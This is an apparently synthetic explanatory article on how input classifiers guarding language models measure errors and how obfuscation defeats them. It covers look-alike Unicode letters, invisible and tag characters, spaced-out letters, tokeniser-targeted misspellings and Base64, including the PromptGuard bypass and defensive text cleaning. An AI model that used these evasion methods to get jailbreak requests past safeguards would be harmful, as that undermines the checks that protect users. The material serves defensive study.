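# Robustness of input classifiers to obfuscated and adaptive jailbreaks

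## What an input classifier does and how its errors are counted

An input classifier is a small model that screens requests to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Before the language model answers a request, the classifier estimates how likely the request is to be harmful. If the estimate is above a set threshold, the service blocks the request. Engineers also call the classifier a guard model or prompt guard, and they call the language model it protects the guarded model.

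Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but the training doesn't always work. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. An input classifier is a separate safeguard, which the developer can retrain without changing the guarded model. Many classifiers also screen for prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in an email, web page or other material to override the user's request.

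The weak point of this arrangement is that the classifier and the guarded model are different models processing the same text. An attacker can exploit this through obfuscation, which means rewriting a request so that the classifier gives it a low score but the guarded model can still interpret it.

### From text to verdict

Suppose a user asks a harmless question, "How do I get red wine out of a wool carpet?" A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, the units that a language model reads. It usually keeps common words whole and splits rare ones. The classifier turns the sequence of tokens into a score from 0 to 1, say 0.02. The software compares this score with a threshold the developer set beforehand, say 0.7. Since the score is below the threshold, the request goes on to the guarded model. If the score had been 0.9, the user would have seen a refusal.

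Some systems have more than these two outcomes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a design with two thresholds for Google's Gemini models. A probe, which is a classifier that needs very little compute and works from numbers the guarded model has already computed, decides the clear cases. Requests that score between the thresholds go to a language model that needs more compute, so a wider gap between the thresholds increases the total compute used. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a similar cascade at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in which about 10% of traffic reaches the second stage (their classifiers also read the model's answer). A mistaken flag at the first stage then uses extra computing time but does not cause a refusal. A developer can also use a fallback, which sends a flagged request to a less capable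 model.

### Kinds of classifier

Small encoders need the least compute of the classifiers that process the text itself. Encoders are language models that represent text but do not generate it. Developers fine-tune (further train) them on prompts labelled harmful or harmless. Meta's PromptGuard 2 is a current example.

Other developers fine-tune a text-generating model to produce a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". Meta's LlamaGuard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard work this way. So does the input classifier that Cunningham and colleagues tested, which Anthropic made from Claude Haiku 3.5, one of its smaller commercial models.

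A general language model can also classify inputs without special training if the developer writes an instruction asking it whether a request is harmful. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested a Llama model this way with four wordings of the instruction. The developer can change the policy by editing the instruction. However, every check requires a full run of a language model, which is why the Gemini design uses its prompted model only for uncertain cases.

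### Two error rates and one threshold

A classifier can miss a harmful request or block a harmless one. Two rates describe how it does on each side:

True-positive rate = harmful requests blocked ÷ all harmful requests

False-positive rate = harmless requests blocked ÷ all harmless requests

The share of harmful requests that get through, the false-negative rate, is one minus the true-positive rate.

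Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but lets more harmful requests through. Spam filtering involves the same tradeoff. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues ran a statistical filter on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones, and derived its threshold from the score given to each outcome. A correct decision scored 1 and a missed spam message scored −1. If blocking a legitimate message scores −10, the filter should block only when the odds of spam exceed (1 + 10) ÷ (1 + 1), or 5.5 to 1. A larger penalty for blocking legitimate messages raises the required odds.

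| Penalty for blocking a legitimate message | Odds of spam needed to block | Spam missed (of 481) | Legitimate messages blocked (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 to 1 | 94 | 2 |
| 100 | 50.5 to 1 | 124 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 500.5 to 1 | 165 | 1 |

Between the first row and the last, the true-positive rate falls from 80% to 66%, all to save one legitimate message.

Developers of language models usually set the threshold to meet a target refusal rate on harmless inputs. Cunningham and colleagues chose theirs so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Harmless training examples therefore affect security too. If harmless chemistry questions score high, the developer has to raise the threshold to keep refusals down, which lets more attacks through. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper on the predecessor system, reports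 that adding synthetic harmless examples to the training data improved robustness by over 40%, probably for this reason.

### What a small false-positive rate means at scale

Suppose a service receives 10 million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones a day, and its classifier blocks 95 of the harmful ones. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it also blocks 5,000 harmless requests, so about 2% of its blocks (95 of 5,095) are correct. At a rate of 0.4%, it blocks 40,000 harmless requests, and the share of correct blocks drops to about 0.24%.

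The traffic is invented, but the rates are realistic. Cunningham and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's own count, the company's newer system flags 0.05% of production traffic and its predecessor 0.38%.

Catching more of the harmful requests would hardly raise the share of blocks that are correct. A classifier that caught all 100 would still be right in only 2% of its blocks at the lower false-positive rate. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000. A block is therefore poor evidence against the person who sent the request, and a company that suspended accounts because of a single block would mostly suspend innocent people. Refusing a single request because of a block can still be acceptable, since at a false-positive rate of 0.05% only one harmless request in 2,000 is refused.

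Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is nearly useless here because a classifier that blocked nothing would be 99.999% accurate on this traffic.

### Attack success rate

Research on jailbreaks mostly reports the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed. Success can mean that a request passed the classifier, or that it also drew a harmful answer from the guarded model. A request garbled enough to pass the classifier may be too garbled for the model to carry out, in which case it succeeds only by the first definition. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared 20 attacks on 11 models, counting harmful answers as successes. They found that a low success rate sometimes reflected a model's failure to carry out the altered request rather than better safety. The rate also changed when they gave the automated judge different information about the same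 answers.

Then there is the number of tries. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, separate several formulas that go by the same name, among them:

Average success = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

Success within N tries = harmful goals reached at least once in N attempts ÷ all harmful goals

Some authors also count a goal as reached if any of several variants of an attack works. An attack that works one time in ten, independently each time, scores 10% by the first formula and 65% by the second with ten tries. As a control, Luo and Han sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Vicuna, an older open model. With 5 tries per goal, 58% of the goals drew a harmful answer; with 80 tries, 98% did. Attack success rates are therefore hard to compare unless papers report the number of tries.

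### Why a fixed test says little about an opponent

All these rates come from a set of examples that somebody collected and labelled. Standard machine learning assumes that future inputs will come from the same source and that the source won't change in response to the classifier. Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that this fails for spam, because spammers adapt their messages to the filter. They modelled this as a game in which the spammer loses something with each change to a message, so a rational spammer makes changes only while the loss is smaller than the gain from getting through. For example, an advertisement is worthless to its sender if it is so disguised that it no longer sells anything. Jailbreakers face a similar limit, because they gain nothing from a request that the guarded model cannot understand.

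They then let the spammer add up to 20 words to each message. At the lowest penalty setting, the number of missed spam messages rose from 94 to all 481. The number of legitimate messages blocked stayed at 2 because nobody had altered the legitimate mail, so an operator who watched only for complaints from honest users would not have noticed the attack.

A filter that took the spammer's best strategy into account missed only 93 messages and blocked no legitimate ones. But this result assumed that each side knew the other's costs and that the spammer did not expect the filter to adapt. A year later, Lowd and Meek called such assumptions unrealistic in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* and measured attacks by spammers who know less. They trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 labelled messages from Hotmail users and counted how many innocent-looking words spammers had to add to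 get half of the blocked spam through. Spammers needed at most 150 words if they could only guess, and about 30 if they could send test messages and see which ones arrived.

With both filters set to a false-positive rate of 10%, one missed 31% less spam than the other, so it would have done better on any ordinary test. Under the strongest attack that used test messages, however, it took 9 added words to get spam past the more accurate filter and 29 to get past the other. The more accurate filter put heavy weight on a few individual words, so an attacker who found them needed little else. Finding them took more than 60,000 test messages, which is a small number for someone sending millions.

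Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. In a preliminary experiment, it restored both filters to about their original performance, but Lowd and Meek had to assume that defenders could retrain faster than spammers could find new words. Modern classifiers do not simply add up word weights, but attackers still choose the input and learn something from every refusal.

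### Open guard models on new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten openly available guard models on 1,445 prompts, 935 that should be blocked and 510 harmless ones. Most prompts came from public collections, but Young wrote 145 new ones, many framed as business or research questions. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%. Its accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones.

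Young concludes that all the models performed worse on unseen prompts, but the comparison is uneven because the public set contains 500 harmless conversations and the new set only ten harmless prompts. A model that lets nearly everything through classifies most of those conversations correctly, which greatly raises its score on the public set. Young's totals give the true-positive rate on each set, within a range that depends on how each model handled the ten harmless prompts.

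| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful blocked, public (calculated) | Harmful blocked, new (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

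The drop is real and very large for the three strongest models, but it disappears for LlamaGuard-3-8B, which caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which Young singles out as generalising best, blocked about half of the harmful prompts in each set, but also 34% of the harmless ones.

Differences in threshold also make the rankings hard to interpret. LlamaGuard-3-1B scored 59.9% and the larger LlamaGuard-3-8B 48.4%, which Young takes as a sign that smaller models may generalise better. But the smaller model blocked 36% of the harmless prompts, while the larger one blocked under 3%. Because two-thirds of the test prompts are harmful, the stricter model scores higher almost automatically. The 510 harmless prompts are also too few to detect a false-positive rate of 0.05%, since the expected number of errors at that rate is about a quarter of one.

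Two models also sometimes answered the prompt instead of giving a verdict, a failure possible only when a classifier is built on a model that generates text. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%.

The 145 new prompts give only rough figures. The margin of error is 8.2 percentage points either way, and Young chose framings that seemed likely to work. Young reports close agreement between annotators on the labels, but some of the published examples look harmless. In one, a customer asks to return a purchase late after a death in the family, and a classifier that lets this through has arguably made no mistake. Some miss rates in the paper's text also differ from those in its main table. None of this seems enough to explain a fall from 90% to about a third.

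Young suspects that some guard models were trained on the public prompts, but does not claim to have proved it. Fomin, of the security company Zenity, found a cause that requires no such leak. He trained probes on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts and measured the chance that a random malicious prompt would score above a random harmless one. The chance was 0.996 in the usual test, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets, and 0.912 when he held out each dataset in turn. Many of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier can do well by recognising where a prompt came from. A separate model identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time. Fomin's probes differ from the models in Young's test, which take text as input, so the same cause is only plausible there. His prompts were also fixed in advance, so the drop occurred without any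 attacker adapting to the classifier.

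## How altered characters change what a classifier reads

An attacker can change the characters in a prompt that the classifier blocks so that a human reader still sees the same or nearly the same words. This is possible because computers store text as numbers, and different numbers can produce the same shape on a screen.

### Text that looks the same

Unicode, the standard that nearly all software uses for text, gives each character a number called a code point. The Latin letter "a" has code point 97. The Cyrillic letter "а", used in Russian, looks identical in most fonts but has code point 1072.

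Cyrillic has look-alikes for four of the six letters in "carpet" (c, a, p and e), so 2⁴ = 16 different strings look like "carpet" on screen. A plain search for one of them won't find the other 15.

| Kind of character | Ordinary use | How appearance and content come apart |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | Writing Russian, Greek and other languages | A letter from another alphabet replaces a Latin one without a visible difference |
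| Zero-width characters | Marking where a long word may break; separating letters in Persian | The text contains an extra character that takes up no space |
| Tag characters | Encoding the flags of England, Scotland and Wales | These form an invisible copy of the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation |
| Combining marks | Accents | "é" can be one character, or an "e" followed by a separate accent |
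| Direction controls | Mixing Hebrew or Arabic with English | Letters appear in a different order from the one in which the computer stores them |
| Emoji | Pictures in messages | One picture can consist of several characters: a woman, an invisible joiner and a laptop make a woman at a computer |

All of these characters have legitimate uses, so a service with users around the world can't reject them outright. Normalisation, which converts different encodings of the same visible text to one standard form, removes only some of the differences.

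In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher and colleagues showed that text classifiers can be fooled by sentences that look identical to the originals but contain look-alike letters, invisible characters, text-direction controls or control characters that delete text. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), which applies the method to automated fact-checking, attributes the damage mainly to the tokeniser. When a character is missing from its vocabulary, the tokeniser substitutes a general "unknown" token or picks the wrong word fragments. The attack needed no access to the classifier's internals, and the changes often fell on names and main verbs, the words that mattered most to the claim.

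### How the tokens change

Many large language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE) to cut text into tokens. A BPE tokeniser starts with very small pieces and merges neighbouring pairs in a fixed order, based on how often the pairs occur in a large body of text. *Tokenization Confusion* (Chester, 2025) works through the word "hello" with the tokeniser of Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models. At each step, the tokeniser merges the pair with the lowest rank, which is the pair that comes earliest in the fixed order.

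| Step | Possible merges, with their ranks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | he 383, el 301, ll 654, lo 385 | h + el + l + o |
| 2 | hel 49,122, ell 613, lo 385 | h + el + lo |
| 3 | hel 49,122, ello 4,791 | h + ello |
| 4 | hello 14,990 | hello |

Adding a space in the middle of "hello" gives "hel lo". The tokeniser splits the text at the space before it merges anything, so no merge can cross the gap and the token "hello" never forms. The first half becomes the token "hel", whose high rank means that it is rare.

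Replacing the Latin "e" with a Cyrillic "е" has a similar effect. The pairs "he" and "el" no longer occur, so the tokenizer can't make the merges that led to "hello", and the word stays split into smaller pieces.

If a five-letter word is normally one token, putting spaces between its letters turns it into at least five. The average token length falls from five characters to at most 1.8, counting the spaces. *Broken-Token* (2025) describes this as typical of disguised text, which BPE tokenisers split into many more and much shorter tokens than ordinary text.

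### Why the score changes

A classifier receives text as tokens rather than letters. It looks up each token in a table that gives every token in its vocabulary a list of numbers, called an embedding. The tokens "hello" and "hel" have separate embeddings, and the table doesn't record that they share three letters. The classifier has to learn any connection between them from its training data.

During fine-tuning, the classifier learns which tokens and combinations of tokens go with the label "harmful". If altering a word replaces its usual tokens with ones that rarely occurred in harmful training examples, the tokens that raised the score are gone. Chester found that PromptGuard 2's classification of a simple attack depended heavily on two tokens, much as one of Lowd and Meek's spam filters relied on a few words.

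*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) gives a formal way to describe the size of the change. Represent each token as a column of zeros with a single 1 in the row for that token. Replacing one token by another removes a 1 from one row and adds a 1 in another, so the column moves by a distance of √(1² + 1²) = √2. If k tokens change, the whole input moves by at most √(2k). Suppose the embedding table can stretch a distance by a factor of at most E, and the rest of the classifier by a factor of at most L. Then:

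Largest possible change in score = L × E × √(2k)

Changing 16 tokens instead of one therefore quadruples the upper bound, though a well-trained classifier's output may change much less. The formula also compares tokens position by position, so splitting one word near the start of a prompt can make k large by shifting every later token.

There are too many altered spellings for developers to put them all into the training data. *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), a paper on evading hate-speech detectors, points out that a word of n letters can be split in two at n − 1 places, so "carpet" can be split in five ways. A sentence of ten six-letter words, each either whole or split once, has 6¹⁰ versions, or about 60 million, so a classifier has to learn something general about split words.

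The same paper compares detectors that work on whole words with those that work on single characters. If someone removes all the spaces from a comment, a word-based detector receives one long unknown word, while a character-based detector loses only the spaces. Tokenisers like Qwen's are in between, since they keep common words whole but can split other text into fragments.

### Why the guarded model often still understands

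The altered text also reaches the guarded model as unusual tokens, yet large models often recover the meaning. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) tests the effect of the tokens alone by keeping the text the same and changing only how it is split. The tokeniser of Llama 3, a Meta language model, normally splits the word "tokenization" into "token" and "ization", but "token", "iza" and "tion" is an equally valid split. Language models still gave meaningful responses to requests split in unusual ways, including unsafe requests that they should have refused. Chester notes that someone using a website or an ordinary programming interface can't choose the tokens directly, so the experiment is better evidence about what models understand than about what most attackers can do.

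Chester attributes this to model size. PromptGuard 2 has 86 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and he doubts that so small a model can work out the meaning of scrambled fragments. He estimates that OpenAI's o3 has hundreds of billions, though OpenAI has not published the figure. A large model was also trained on far more misspelt and badly formatted text, and it can use the intact words in a sentence to infer the damaged ones.

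But size can't be the whole explanation. *Emoji Attack* (2024) tested four open models that judge whether text is safe, including versions of WildGuard and Llama Guard, and found that small changes in token boundaries could mislead them too. WildGuard has about 7 billion parameters, some 80 times as many as PromptGuard 2. These models were judging answers rather than requests, but changes in token boundaries pose the same problem for both tasks. A plausible reason is that fine-tuning taught the models to judge normally written text, and that their ability to read damaged text doesn't fully carry over to their verdicts.

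Chester expects companies to use classifiers like PromptGuard 2 mostly to guard smaller models that they run themselves, since the largest models are better at resisting attacks without one. A small model may be no better than the classifier at reading the altered text, in which case the attack fails.

### Six detection systems under attack

In *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six systems that detect prompt injections and jailbreaks, including Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and Meta's PromptGuard. They used 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks. Some of their attacks inserted or replaced characters. Others used adversarial machine learning, in which an algorithm looks for changes that lower a classifier's score. Both approaches got prompts past the detectors, with success rates of up to 100%.

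That figure describes the attacker's best results, not typical ones. The smaller set of prompts also gives a less precise estimate. If all 78 jailbreaks in a test get through, the true success rate on similar jailbreaks could still be as low as about 96%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 476 out of 476, it would be at least 99.4%. The difference hardly matters to a defender, since a filter that misses 96% of altered jailbreaks offers little protection against them.

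A more important limitation is that the success rate measures how many prompts pass the detector, not how many get a harmful answer from a guarded model, although Hackett and colleagues say that the altered prompts remained useful to an attacker. If 90% of altered prompts passed a detector and the guarded model gave a harmful answer to 20% of those, only 18% of all attempts would produce a harmful answer. That share would also depend on the guarded model, so it can't be inferred from an evasion rate alone.

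Hackett and colleagues' other main finding is that an open model can help an attacker evade detectors whose inner workings the attacker can't inspect. They used the open model to rank the words in a prompt by their importance to its verdict. This presumably worked because different detectors rely on similar words. It weakens one of the defender's advantages, because a service can notice or limit large numbers of test messages, like those that Lowd and Meek's spammers needed, but can't see what an attacker does with an open model on another computer.

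### The family of tokeniser matters

Evasion also depends on how a classifier's tokeniser chooses between possible ways to split a word. In *The TokenBreak Attack*, Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025), of the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested small spelling changes on classifiers with different tokenisers. Classifiers with BPE or WordPiece tokenisers were vulnerable, but those with Unigram tokenisers were not.

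WordPiece splits a word from the left, taking the longest piece that is in its vocabulary and then repeating this on what remains. An extra letter at the front can therefore change how the whole word is split. In an example from Evans and colleagues, "instructions" is normally one token, but "finstructions" becomes "fins", "truct" and "ions". A human reader sees a typing error, and a large language model can usually treat it as one, but the classifier no longer receives the token for "instructions".

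A Unigram tokeniser scores each piece in its vocabulary by how common it is, then chooses the split with the highest total. Suppose the altered word is "finstructions" and, with invented numbers, "f" scores −6, "instructions" −11, "fins" −13, "truct" −13 and "ions" −9. Splitting the word into "f" and "instructions" gives −17, while "fins", "truct" and "ions" give −35. The tokeniser therefore chooses the first split, which keeps the familiar token "instructions" intact.

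Developers rarely choose a tokeniser separately, because it comes with the model they fine-tune. BERT, a widely used encoder, uses WordPiece, its successor RoBERTa uses BPE, and Microsoft's mDeBERTa uses Unigram. Anyone who knows which model a classifier came from can predict whether this kind of misspelling is likely to work. Switching to a base model with a different tokeniser may be an easy improvement for a defender, though it means retraining the classifier.

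But a Unigram tokeniser does not protect against every change to the characters. Meta built PromptGuard on mDeBERTa, which uses a Unigram tokeniser, and a different change defeated PromptGuard within a week of its release.

### The failure and repair of PromptGuard

Meta released the first PromptGuard on 23 July 2024. In the model's documentation, *Prompt Guard 86M*, Meta reported that the model caught 97.5% of jailbreaks from a collection it had not been trained on, with a false-positive rate of 3.9%. Meta also warned that attackers could study the openly available model and design attacks against it.

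Six days later, the security company Robust Intelligence published a much simpler attack. In *Bypassing Meta’s LLaMA Classifier* (2024), the company's researchers put spaces between the letters of 450 harmful prompts. PromptGuard had flagged all 450 originals but flagged only one of the altered versions (0.2%).

The perfect score on the originals doesn't show that PromptGuard could tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because the test included no harmless prompts. PromptGuard had separate labels for jailbreaks and injections, and Robust Intelligence counted either as a detection. The injection label covered almost any instruction addressed to a language model, and Meta recommended it for material such as web pages, not for users' own messages. A model that labels most instructions as injections would flag most harmful requests, but also many harmless ones. Still, changing the spacing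 alone cut detections from 450 to one.

Robust Intelligence found the weakness by comparing PromptGuard's embeddings with those of the original mDeBERTa. Fine-tuning had noticeably changed the embeddings of words such as "poem" and "news", but barely changed those of single letters. Few training examples probably contained isolated letters, so the classifier had little chance to learn to connect them with attacks. This evidence is only suggestive, because fine-tuning also changes the layers that process the embeddings. The researchers say that language models understand spaced-out prompts, but they don't report how often these prompts produce harmful answers.

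Meta acknowledged the problem and began working on a fix. OECD's *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed* (2024), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, records no actual harm from it. In March 2025 another security company, Mindgard, reported that attackers could still evade the classifier. According to its *Meta Prompt Guard Guardrail Evasion* (2025), Mindgard told Meta on 11 March and published the report on 13 March.

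PromptGuard 2 followed that spring. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, Meta's documentation for the larger of its two versions, lists more training data, a new training objective and a modified tokeniser designed to resist inserted spaces and fragmented words. Meta also dropped the injection label, which it had found too broad to be useful, and PromptGuard 2 flags only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), Meta's paper on its wider set of safeguards, recommends a separate component for subtler attacks.

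Meta's documentation does not explain how the new tokenisation works, but Chester inspected the published tokeniser and found that it removes all spaces before splitting the text. This turns "h e l l o" and "hello" into the same string, so spacing out the letters no longer changes the tokens. *All You Need is "Love"* had proposed the same remedy for character-based detectors seven years earlier.

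Removing the spaces also removes information. "Now here" and "nowhere" become identical, and the tokeniser has to infer where words begin and end. Chester found that some attacks could still pass PromptGuard 2 and remain understandable to a guarded model, although he had no rule that worked on every guarded model.

The new training objective addresses a different problem, false positives on unfamiliar text. During training, Meta penalises the model for extreme outputs on harmless prompts, measured by a quantity called energy:

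Energy = −log(eᵃ + eᵇ)

Here a and b are the raw outputs for "benign" and "malicious". Outputs of 2 and 0 give an energy of about −2.1, and outputs of 10 and 0 give about −10. Penalising large negative energies discourages the model from fitting the harmless training examples too closely.

Meta's own tests show a large improvement:

| Meta's measurement | PromptGuard 1 | PromptGuard 2 (86M) |
|---|---|---|
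| Chance that a random attack scores above a random harmless prompt (English) | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| Attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate (English) | 21.2% | 97.5% |
| Attacks prevented in AgentDojo, a test of AI agents, at a 3% loss of usefulness | 67.6% | 81.2% |

The first two rows also show that a classifier with a good overall score can still miss most attacks when it is set to raise few false alarms. PromptGuard 1 would have missed almost four in five attacks if it were set to flag only 1% of harmless prompts, even without any altered characters.

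None of these figures measures the effect of the tokeniser repair. Meta credits the new training objective for the rise from 21.2% to 97.5% and publishes no separate result for altered text. Chester's inspection is therefore better evidence that the repair works against letter spacing, but he didn't repeat the 450-prompt test.

Meta tells developers in its *Prompt Guard* documentation to move to PromptGuard 2, but the first version is still available, and its download page showed 897,744 downloads in one month. It is not known how many of those copies screen requests for a live service.

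## Cleaning text before it is classified

A defender can undo many of these alterations before the classifier reads the text. PromptGuard 2 does this when it removes spaces. A fuller cleaning process converts characters to a standard form, removes invisible ones, replaces look-alike letters, rejoins spaced-out words and decodes common encodings. Cleaning takes little computation. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a test of prompt injections hidden in web pages, Unicode normalisation added less than 0.5% to the system's response time. Every step also changes some ordinary text, which is a harder problem than the added computation.

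### Unicode normalisation

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four standard forms, of which NFC and NFKC matter most here. NFC merges encodings that should always look the same. It splits each character into its parts, puts any accents in a fixed order and recombines them, so that "é" has one encoding however the user typed it. NFKC also merges characters that look different but stand for the same letter or number. It turns the full-width "ｃ" used in East Asian typesetting into "c" and a circled 1 into a plain 1.

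NFC does little harm, but it removes little that an attacker would use. NFKC removes more, but it sometimes changes the meaning of the text. For example, it turns "10²" into "102". The Unicode Consortium therefore warns against applying it blindly to arbitrary text. Neither form changes text made up only of basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation.

Neither form turns a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin one, because Unicode treats them as different letters. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that look-alike letters fooled a detector of AI-written text 41% of the time, both with and without NFKC. Zero-width characters also survive both forms.

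Joining two normalised pieces of text can produce text that is not normalised, for example when the second piece begins with a combining accent. A service that builds a prompt from several pieces should normalise the whole prompt after joining them.

### Mapping look-alike letters

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Technical Standard 39, 2026) contains a table that maps look-alike characters to a common prototype. To compare two strings, a program separates accents from their letters, deletes invisible characters, replaces each remaining character with its prototype and separates accents again. If the results match, the strings are confusable. A website can use this method to detect that someone has registered "pаypаl" with two Cyrillic letters.

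The look-alike table's output is meant for comparing strings, not for reading. The table turns the digit 1 into a small L, so using its output as a classifier's input would introduce misspellings into normal text. The blogger paultendo found in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* that the table also conflicts with NFKC. One of the 31 characters is the old long s, "ſ", which NFKC turns into "s" and the table turns into "f". As a result, "wiſe" becomes "wise" if NFKC runs first and "wife" if the table is applied first.

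A smaller table may work better. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) compared the full list with a table of 47 pairs, nearly all Cyrillic or Greek, using each to clean the input to nine detectors of AI-written text.

| Measurement | 47-pair table | Full Unicode list |
|---|---|---|
| Mappings to basic Latin characters | 47 | 1,861 |
| Detection of look-alike text after cleaning, relative to unaltered text | 86–104% | 80–105% |
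| Unaltered documents that the cleaning changed | 3% | 15% |
| Detectors that flagged more unaltered human text | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

Shill and Nandi report that the full list removed 98.0% of the substituted letters and the small table removed 61.8%, but the full list restored detection no better than the small table did. However, they had matched the small table to the program that altered the test documents. An attacker who knew the table's 47 pairs could use other look-alikes, so the comparison favours the small table more than a real attack would.

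Either table damages text in other alphabets. The Russian word "сор" (litter) becomes the English word "cop". Longer Russian words become a mix of Latin and Cyrillic letters, which is the kind of text the step should remove.

A defender can limit the damage by replacing letters only in words that mix alphabets. But some legitimate names mix them, such as "α-tocopherol", a form of vitamin E, whose Greek alpha would become an "a". The rule also misses words written entirely in look-alikes, which is possible for "scope" because Cyrillic has a match for every letter.

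### Removing invisible characters

The simplest approach is to delete every invisible character on a list. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, does this for text from untrusted sources. Its list includes the zero-width joiner and non-joiner, which control whether neighbouring letters connect.

Some languages need zero-width joiners and non-joiners. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with a non-joiner and "names of" without it. The usual Malayalam spelling of "eyewitness" contains a non-joiner, and the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka looks wrong without its joiner. Removing joiners also splits emoji made of several pictures into separate ones.

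A more careful rule keeps a joiner or non-joiner only where it normally affects the script. The Unicode Consortium recommends such a rule for names in computer systems. The rule allows a non-joiner between letters that would otherwise connect, and either character after a virama, the sign that suppresses a vowel in Indic scripts. Neither case occurs in English, so the rule would still remove joiners between English letters. It doesn't cover emoji, which need their own exception, and in Tamil it allows many joiners that make no visible difference.

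Tag characters need different treatment because they can spell out a hidden sentence. If the service deletes them only from the classifier's copy, the classifier scores the visible text while the guarded model also receives the hidden sentence. The service should delete them from both copies or convert them to ordinary letters for the classifier to score. The flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales again need an exception.

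### Rejoining and decoding

A program can rejoin spaced letters by looking for runs of single letters separated by spaces. It turns "w o o l" into "wool", but it also turns "a w o o l" into "awool", because nothing marks where the first word ends. A dictionary helps with common words, but not with names or slang. The program would also join runs that occur in ordinary text, such as "x y z" in a geometry question.

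Encodings are harder to handle because the defender has to recognise them before undoing them. Base64, which email and web software use to send files as text, turns every three bytes into four ordinary characters, so "wool" becomes "d29vbA==". Because those characters include the letters of the English alphabet, most four-letter English words are also valid Base64. For example, "wool" decodes to a control character and a percent sign. A decoder therefore has to try each candidate and keep only results that look like language. Developers also paste Base64 images and certificates into chatbots, so the presence of Base64 alone is weak evidence of malicious intent.

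In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of AI agents that make payments, one input scanner recognised look-alike characters, zero-width characters, full-width letters and HTML character codes without a separate decoder, but missed instructions in Base64 and in the percent codes used in web addresses. Text can also be encoded twice. The proposed remedy, which the study did not test, is to decode repeatedly until nothing changes and to scan the text after each round. This only works for encodings on the defender's list, and a live service must also limit the number of rounds and the size of the decoded text.

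A prompted language model can take over some of this work. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) tested an added input check that prompts a model to flag encoded content. Detection rose from 13.3% to 100% for attacks in Base64, from 25% to 95% for look-alike text, and from 40% to 100% for zero-width text. The test had only 200 attacks across all categories, so each percentage rests on few examples. The full system also checks answers, so a request that passes needs three model calls in sequence instead of one.

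### One string through the chain

The altered sentence below is a question about how to remove red wine from a wool carpet. The dot marks a zero-width space, and the "а" in "carpet" is Cyrillic.

| Step | Text afterwards |
|---|---|
| Original input | Remove cmVkIHdpbmU= from my w o o l ｃаr·pet |
| NFKC replaces the full-width "ｃ" | Remove cmVkIHdpbmU= from my w o o l cаr·pet |
| Deletion of the zero-width space | Remove cmVkIHdpbmU= from my w o o l cаrpet |
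| A small look-alike table replaces the Cyrillic "а" | Remove cmVkIHdpbmU= from my w o o l carpet |
| Rejoining of single letters | Remove cmVkIHdpbmU= from my wool carpet |
| Base64 decoding | Remove red wine from my wool carpet |

Decoding comes last because a single invisible character inside the Base64 would make it fail. The decoded text could also contain altered characters, so the chain then has to run again from the first step.

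The choice of look-alike table also matters here. The full Unicode list maps a capital I to a small L and a small m to the two letters "rn", so it would have turned the Base64 text into "crnVklHdpbrnU=". That string does not decode to anything readable, so the words "red wine" would never have reached the classifier.

### Source code and the uncleaned copy

Cleaning is especially likely to damage source code. Python uses indentation to mark which lines belong together, so collapsing repeated spaces can change what a program does. A programmer may also be asking why two identical-looking names don't match, in which case cleaning removes the error they are asking about. Skipping code blocks avoids these problems but gives attackers a place to put altered characters. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* lists this gap among the failures of its normalisation step.

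Most of this damage matters less if only the classifier reads the cleaned text. A Persian speaker still gets an answer to the original question, and the only risk is a wrong score from the classifier. If the service also passes the cleaned text to the guarded model, attackers can no longer exploit differences between the two inputs, but users get answers to altered questions.

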